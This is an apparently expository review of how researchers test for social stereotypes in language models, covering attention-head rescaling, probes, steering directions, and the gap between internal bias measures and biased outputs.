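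ATLAS first runs the model to find the more likely answer, for example "grandfather". It averages the attention from the last token of the question to "grandfather" over all heads in each layer, and picks the three layers where this average is highest. Starting with the top layer, it multiplies the attention weights on "grandfather" by smaller and smaller factors, down to 0.01, and stops when the ratio begins to rise again. It then does the same in the next layer.

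To average over questions, Adiga and colleagues converted each ratio b into exp(1 − b), which is 1 when the answers are equally likely and 0.37 when one is twice as likely as the other. For questions about age, ATLAS raised the average from 0.309 to 0.746 in GPT-J and from 0.399 to 0.514 in Llama 3. The average rose in every category and model, with almost no loss of fluency.

So attention to a person in the question does affect the answer. The size of the improvement is less informative, because ATLAS searches for the best factor separately for each question, using the same ratio that the score is based on. With that search, almost any adjustment that can shift the two probabilities would improve the score. Rescaling the chosen layers in GPT-J reduced the ratio more than rescaling random layers did, which is better evidence that the chosen layers matter.

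ATLAS also doesn't teach the model to say that the answer is unknown. After the rescaling, GPT-J often switched to the other person, for example from the grandfather to the grandson, which is no more correct when there is no evidence for either. It switched in 59 percent of the questions about age and 83 percent of those about race and economic status combined.

Adiga and colleagues first tried to find the layers by the attention difference between the two people, which they considered more intuitive. This worked less well than using attention to the likelier answer alone in all 11 categories of one test. For age, it scored 0.609, compared with 0.746 for the other method. One possible reason is that the intervention can only reduce attention to the likelier answer, so it can make the largest change where that attention is high. A layer with a large attention difference can still be a poor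 place to change the answer.

### Balanced attention during step-by-step reasoning

Changing the prompt can also alter attention without intervening inside the model. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) asked five decoders multiple-choice questions. Each question had a stereotypical answer, an anti-stereotypical answer and an option such as "cannot be determined", which was always correct. They compared the models' direct answers with their answers after being told to think step by step.

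Reasoning raised Llama 3 8B's share of correct answers from 43 to 76 percent on one test, but lowered the share from 85 to 68 percent on another test for QwQ, a model trained to reason.

To see what happened inside three of the models, the researchers computed a Stereotype Attention Score for each head. The score is based on the logarithm of the attention to the stereotypical answer divided by the attention to the anti-stereotypical one, summed over the positions in the prompt. Weights of 0.06 and 0.03 give a ratio of 2 and a positive logarithm. Equal weights give 0, so a score near zero can mean that the head attends equally to both answers or hardly attends to either.

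The scores varied with a model's answer. When a model chose the stereotypical answer, certain clusters of heads attended more to it. The scores changed sign when the model chose the anti-stereotypical answer and were close to zero when it chose the correct one. Step-by-step reasoning brought the scores closer to zero overall. Pearman and colleagues attribute this to the heads dividing their attention more evenly, not to consistent suppression of their activity.

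They describe these clusters as central to the choice of answer, but they observed the heads without changing them. Earlier layers may have already determined the answer, and these heads may attend to that option to output it. The scores would then reflect the choice without having helped cause it. Reducing the attention of these heads, as ATLAS does, would show whether they influence the answer.

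Pearman and colleagues also trained small classifiers, known as probes, to predict the chosen answer from the vectors in a single layer. Most probes were accurate, whether the layer's attention scores were strong or weak. Reasoning did not consistently make the answer harder to predict. So even when attention was balanced, the vectors still contained the information needed to tell a biased answer from a correct one.

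### Internal measures and biased outputs

A correlation with the answer might be enough for someone who only wants to detect bias. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* looks for signs of bias and other failures, such as made-up facts, in a model's internal activity. It first sorts the model's features into 270 groups that respond to similar tasks. It then tests each group's supposed function by changing its activity and checking whether the output changes as expected, a test that attention weights alone do not provide.

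Measures taken inside a model can also fail to predict how a finished application treats people. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues trained hundreds of systems to resolve pronouns or detect hate speech, in English and Spanish. They compared the WEAT scores of the word vectors with how unequally the systems performed across groups, and found no correlation that held reliably across tasks and languages. A developer who chose the vectors with the lowest WEAT score could have ended up with a more biased application. The study concerned fixed word vectors, so it doesn't prove the same about attention in encoders, but it does mean that the link between internal measures and application bias needs testing in each case.

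Later evidence suggests that the problem also affects transformers. In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza (2026) adapted the method of Ma and colleagues to two decoders, GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B. A probe on the outputs of their attention heads distinguished stereotypical from anti-stereotypical sentences with 73 percent accuracy in GPT-2 and 80 percent in Llama. D'Souza then ranked the individual entries of the heads' output vectors. Removing about 5 percent of these entries reduced the probe's accuracy to chance.

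Switching off the highest-ranked entries inside the models barely changed their average stereotype scores on StereoSet, which fell from 55.97 to 55.85 in GPT-2 and from 58.22 to 57.68 in Llama. The models evidently did not depend on the entries that the probe used.

D'Souza attributes this to redundancy. Because each layer only adds to the existing vector, removing one source of information leaves the others in place. In GPT-2, a probe given only the word vectors from before the first layer was also about 73 percent accurate. Much of the information about stereotypes was therefore available before any head computed an attention weight.

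Ma and colleagues may have found larger effects because they pruned whole heads, or because encoders and decoders differ. Either way, a head's usefulness to a probe is a poor substitute for measuring the output after changing the head. Attention differences are also a poor substitute, since more attention to "she" in the translation models did not lead to more correct translations.

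## Whether a learned association amounts to a concept of a group

Suppose a head in BERT gives more attention from "emotional" to "women" than to "men", as in the example from Yang and colleagues. A reader could take this as evidence for any of four claims, some much stronger than others.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The words appeared together in training | Counts from the training text |
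| The model links the words | A difference between paired sentences that persists across wordings and exceeds the difference for neutral words |
| The model uses the link | A change in the output after an intervention on the link |
| The model has a concept of women that includes being emotional | Evidence of use, plus tests with synonyms, correlated words and inferences |

An attention difference is most directly evidence about whether the model links the words. It can't replace counts from the training text, because a model may link two words that rarely appear together if both tend to appear near the same other words.

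In the ClinicalBERT audit, Soetan compares the training text directly with the model. For each word, Soetan counts how often it appears per 10,000 tokens of notes about a group, subtracts the rate in notes about white men, and checks whether the difference has the same sign as the difference in the model's probabilities. If "agitated" appears 6 times per 10,000 tokens for one group and 4 times for white men, and the model also assigns it a higher probability for that group, Soetan counts the result as a reflection of the notes. If the signs differ, the result counts as a contradiction. The method ignores the size of the difference, so 4.1 against 4.0 counts as much as 6 against 4. It also counts "not agitated" as an appearance of "agitated".

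### Information, use and misrepresentation

In the translation models, attention to "she" rose but translations did not improve, which is why showing that a model uses information requires separate evidence. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to describe what such evidence could look like. On this account, a pattern of activity inside a model represents a property of the input if the pattern carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property.

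Information has a standard measure:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activity h. A probe gives a lower limit for this quantity, because its average loss can't be smaller than H(Z | h). If half of the sentences are about women and half about men, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe that identifies the group in new sentences with an average loss of 0.3 bits therefore shows that the activity carries at least 0.7 bits about it.

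To test whether a model uses information about a property, a researcher has to remove that information, leave the rest unchanged, and check whether the output gets worse. Leaving the rest unchanged is difficult because one vector carries information about many properties. In one of Harding's examples, BERT has to choose between "waves" and "wave" after "The man with the children". An intervention meant to erase information about whether the nouns are singular could also damage information about the sentence's grammar, and either change could explain a worse prediction. Switching off a head to remove gender information has the same weakness, because the heads in the search encoders also passed on information about matching words.

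Harding illustrates misrepresentation with an invented case. GPT-3 is given the sentence "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and asked who was unwell. It answers that it was the patient. When "she" is changed to "he", it answers that it was the doctor. One explanation is that the model represents the doctor as male. If the doctor is in fact a woman, changing only the activity that represents the doctor as male should improve the answer. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives a similar account of a network that compares inputs: if part of the network represents two different inputs as the same, this helps explain why the network gives the wrong label.

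*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops misrepresentation from these criteria, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. It also objects that tying representation to one task makes the findings less general. Harding doesn't treat the criteria as a strict definition. For research on stereotypes, however, misrepresentation is useful because it separates what a model has learned about a group from the information in the text. If a model is given "Mark burst into tears while Anna stayed calm" and names Anna as the emotional one, it has got the text wrong. If correcting its internal information about Anna also corrects the answer, that is strong evidence that the stereotype caused the error.

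### What a concept adds

A model could represent that a sentence is about women without having much of a concept of women. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) note that there is no agreed standard for what a concept is. They turned criteria from the philosopher Jerry Fodor into tests for image models.

Lovering and Pavlick's test images came in 18 classes that differed in layout, shape and stroke. A model with a concept of "horizontal" should represent it the same way in every class with this layout, including classes not used to train the probe. Removing "horizontal" from the model's vector should leave shape and stroke intact and damage exactly the predictions that depend on layout. The models did well on reusing concepts across classes and keeping them separate, but not on the test of whether the concepts caused the predictions. Lovering and Pavlick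 thought that better tools for analyzing a model's internal states might change this result.

Similar reasoning suggests four criteria for a concept of a social group. The association should carry over to synonyms and new phrasings, be distinct from associations with correlated words, support inferences, and affect the model's output. A model may meet only some of these criteria. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) argues that possessing a concept is a matter of degree, which suits language models well.

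### Testing "women" and "emotional"

If BERT had a concept of women as emotional, the attention difference should persist when "ladies" or "my sisters" replaces "women", and "tearful" or "sensitive" replaces "emotional". Yang and colleagues pooled many word pairs, which isn't the same test because a few pairs could account for the average.

Studies of model outputs suggest that such transfer is often incomplete. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice to three decoders, including GPT-5.2. They indicated the user's race by a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement, and recorded how each cue changed the answers.

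For the same racial group, the changes from different lists of names correlated at about 0.99. The correlation was 0.84 between names and explicit statements, and only 0.49 between dialect and the other cues. The kind of cue mattered more than the group. Changes for Black and white users correlated at 0.98 when the kind of cue was the same, compared with 0.66 for the same group with different kinds of cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues pointed to racial differences in opposite directions. The count was the same for gender.

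Researchers also can't predict which cue will reveal more bias. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), models produced fairly positive stereotypes when the prompt named African Americans. When only the dialect indicated the group, the stereotypes most resembled those that Americans held in the 1930s. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found the reverse for German, where naming someone as a dialect speaker increased bias more than writing in the dialect did. An attention difference for the word "women" is therefore evidence about that word, and researchers have to test other ways of referring to women separately.

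The association also has to be distinct from associations with correlated words. A head might respond to family life, a topic that often comes up in text about women. If "emotional" attends as strongly to "families" as to "women", the difference in its attention to "women" and "men" may come from this topic. Tonneau and colleagues found a similar problem in outputs. The prompt's reading difficulty predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task. One model, OLMo 2, never identified users as Black from their dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than those of the other two models, so it evidently responded to the wording without classifying the user.

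Inferences are harder to test with attention. *Angry Men, Sad Women* (2024) found that language models link women with sadness, fear and joy, and men with anger and pride. A model with a general concept of women as emotional should predict more anger from women too. An attention difference for "emotional" could come from this general concept, from links to particular emotions, or from a link to the word alone. A better test would describe a situation without using "emotional", such as Anna or Mark hearing bad news, and compare the probabilities of "cried" and "shouted".

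Yang and colleagues switched off the heads they had selected, but their tests of BERT's output covered careers, math, science and the arts, not emotions. The tests therefore don't show whether BERT uses this association. The example supports a link between two words but leaves each of the criteria for a concept untested.

### Stereotypes, definitions and grammar

Some links between a group and a word are not stereotypes. "Grandmother" implies a woman by definition, and "pregnant" nearly does, although some transgender men and nonbinary people also become pregnant. A model that did not link "pregnant" with women would understand ordinary text poorly. In *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) make a similar point about words such as "rich" and "poor", whose associations with status are partly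 definitional and matter less for bias.

Comparing several kinds of target words in the same sentences helps separate these links. The table shows invented attention differences between "women" and "men" for three heads.

| Head | "pregnant" | "emotional" | "tired" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| C | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Head B gives "women" more attention whatever the target word is, so its difference for "emotional" isn't evidence of a stereotype. Head C responds to the near-definitional link with "pregnant" but not to the stereotype. Only head A shows a difference for "emotional" that it doesn't also show for the neutral word. "Men are pregnant" is an unusual sentence, however, so part of the difference for "pregnant" could be a response to an unexpected word.

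Grammar can also produce attention to a group word, for example when a head links a pronoun to the person it refers to. Paired sentences largely control for this in English, because such a head should attend to "she" and "he" alike. They separate grammar from stereotypes less well in languages with grammatical gender. Italian uses *emotive* for emotional women and *emotivi* for emotional men, so changing the group also changes the target word, and a head that tracks agreement could respond to the endings.

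Even a difference that remains after these controls shows only a link between words. Devinney (2025), in *Power(ful) Associations*, argues that research on language technology largely ignores the social and linguistic mechanisms of stereotyping. On that view, whether a link works as a stereotype also depends on how people use and understand the resulting text.

### A map of groups that the model hardly used

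Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, tested separately whether Mistral-7B, a decoder from 2023, contains information about what demographic groups think and whether it uses that information. The study covers 169 groups, each formed by combining two attributes, such as Democrats aged 30 to 49. It does not cover stereotypes about the groups.

Robbani first measured how much the groups differ in Pew Research Center surveys using the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one group's answers would have to move, on average, along the answer scale to match the other's. If half of one group chooses 1 and half chooses 2, and half of another chooses 2 and half chooses 3, the distance is 1. Robbani then gave Mistral a short description of each group, recorded the output of each of its 1,024 heads, and calculated how far apart the groups were in each head. If the groups that differ most in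 the surveys are also farthest apart in a head, the rank correlation ρ between the two sets of distances is high.

ρ reached 0.63 after correction for picking the best of many heads. A single head matched the surveys significantly in all six combinations of attributes. Similar wording in the descriptions explained part of the match, but a clear match remained in five of the six combinations after Robbani controlled for wording.

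The result is based on head outputs rather than attention weights, so it is evidence of information in the heads but not of a difference in attention. A head could have the same attention distribution for Democrats and Republicans and still produce different outputs, because their value vectors can differ.

To test use, Robbani replaced the whole description of the respondent and checked how much closer this brought the model's prediction to the new group's real answers:

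W(p_A, r_B) − W(p_B, r_B),

where W is the Wasserstein distance, p_A and p_B are the model's predictions for groups A and B, and r_B is group B's real answers. The average was about 0.004, compared with a total prediction error of about 0.37, so the swap moved predictions by less than 2 percent of their error. On a different set of questions the figure was 3.2 percent, and 3.9 percent for a version of Mistral with instruction tuning. In the first measurement, movement away from the group's real answers counts as negative, so a model could use the description in a misguided way and still score near zero.

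Robbani also copied the outputs of all 32 heads in layer 11 from one group to another, at the token that stated the group. The table compares the effect on predictions with how well the best heads matched the surveys.

| Attributes | Match with surveys (ρ) | Effect of copying layer 11 (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.63 | 0.022 |
| Education and income | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Religion and party | 0.52 | 0.15 |
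| Race and party | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Race and ideology | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| Race and religion | 0.21 | 0.27 |

Only the effect for race and ideology survived a correction for multiple tests, and that combination's match with the surveys was among the weakest. The model did not make more use of its information about groups where that information matched the surveys better. Six combinations in one model can't establish a general rule, and copying one layer may miss information that other layers also contain. The match with the surveys was also much weaker in most combinations when the prompt contained a survey question. For education and income, ρ for the head that worked across all combinations fell from 0.67 to 0.10, so some of the information may not have been available when the model answered.

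The map also supported few inferences. A probe on the same head came 21 to 31 percent closer to the surveys than the model's own answers did, but neither the probe nor the model gave much information about which groups would agree most with a given statement. Ignoring the respondent's group and predicting the average answer of the other groups was more accurate than either. By the criteria for a concept, the head had information about how groups differ overall, but little that would help predict what a group thinks about a particular issue.

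### Agreement with people's own ratings

Another kind of evidence is whether a model's associations match the stereotypes people report. The 2022 paper *Theory-Grounded Measurement of U.S. Social Stereotypes in English Language Models* compared scores from BERT and RoBERTa with Americans' ratings of how society views 25 groups on 16 pairs of traits, such as cold and warm. One scoring method calculated how much the model's last layer would have to change before a given trait became the most likely word after the group. With this method, Kendall's τ between the scores and the ratings was 0.199 for RoBERTa and 0.116 for BERT. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.199 means the model and the people put about 60 percent of pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance.

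GPT-3.5, a later model, agreed with people more closely. Nicolas and Caliskan asked it to list characteristics that most Americans would use for 87 social categories. The competence implied by its words had a correlation of 0.50 with the competence implied by people's own descriptions, and the correlation for warmth was 0.35. For SBERT, an encoder that represents whole sentences, the correlations were 0.18 and 0.12. Because the prompt asked about Americans' views, the result mainly shows that the model had learned which stereotypes Americans hold, though the study's main conclusions held with a more direct question.

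If a model's association matches one that people make, that is better evidence of a human stereotype than a difference in attention is. But the match doesn't show that the model uses the stereotype in other tasks, since a model can reproduce familiar descriptions without applying them to anyone.

Nicolas and Caliskan also distinguish the direction of a stereotype from how much of it concerns a given trait. Americans rate nurses and doctors as about equally warm and competent, but describe nurses mostly in terms of warmth and doctors mostly in terms of competence. An attention weight has no direction in this sense, so "emotional" may attend to "women" just as strongly in "women are not emotional" as in "women are emotional". The attention difference could therefore come from texts that discuss the stereotype, including texts that reject it.

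### A partisan direction that changes the output

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) looked for a political group in the vectors of Llama 3.1 8B. Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the model and trained a probe in each layer to predict the author's party. The probe's weights define a direction, and a tweet's position along it indicates how Republican or Democratic the text seems. In layer 18, a randomly chosen Republican tweet scored as more Republican than a randomly chosen Democratic one 94.5 percent of the time.

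Tam then changed the model's activity along this direction while it completed 150 prompts. For "Medicare for All would", pushing toward the Democratic side produced praise for fairer and more effective coverage, and pushing toward the Republican side produced "a nightmare for taxpayers". The model also invented quotations and attributed them to real politicians. The intervention affected some prompts without political terms, such as one about the American Dream, but hardly changed advice on cars and home energy.

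This is stronger evidence of a concept than an attention difference is, because the direction transfers to new text and affects the output. But the effects were uneven. In two of the five political examples Tam displays, on repealing Obamacare and enlarging the Supreme Court, pushing toward the Republican side did not produce the usual Republican position. Removing the direction left some answers neutral and others with a clear lean. The two parties' tweets also differ in topic and style, so the direction may capture those differences as well as party. Like the modules trained on groups' own texts, it reflects how party members write rather than what the model associates with them.

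### Attention as a first check

The main argument for comparing attention is that it takes so little time and computing power. Tam's final experiments took more than 50 hours on a powerful processor and about 7 terabytes of storage, after more than 1,000 hours of development. Much of this went into methods for breaking the direction into smaller features, but even a simple probe needs labeled examples and training. BERT can process thousands of short paired sentences in minutes on an ordinary computer, and every run produces the attention weights. A researcher can use them to choose heads for interventions and to rule out weak candidates.

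Comparing the probabilities of masked words takes about as much work as comparing attention, and it measures the model's output directly. Checking attention first is therefore useful mainly for finding where in the model an association might arise. A model may have learned an association even if its attention shows no difference, because the value vectors or the original word vectors may hold it.

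Attention weights alone are not enough to infer that a model has a concept of a group, because the criteria for a concept concern what the model can do with information about the group. A head that had only learned to connect two words that often appear together could produce the same weights as one that contributed to a rich concept of women. Testing more sentences of the same kind would make the attention difference more certain, but it would not help to tell these two heads apart.
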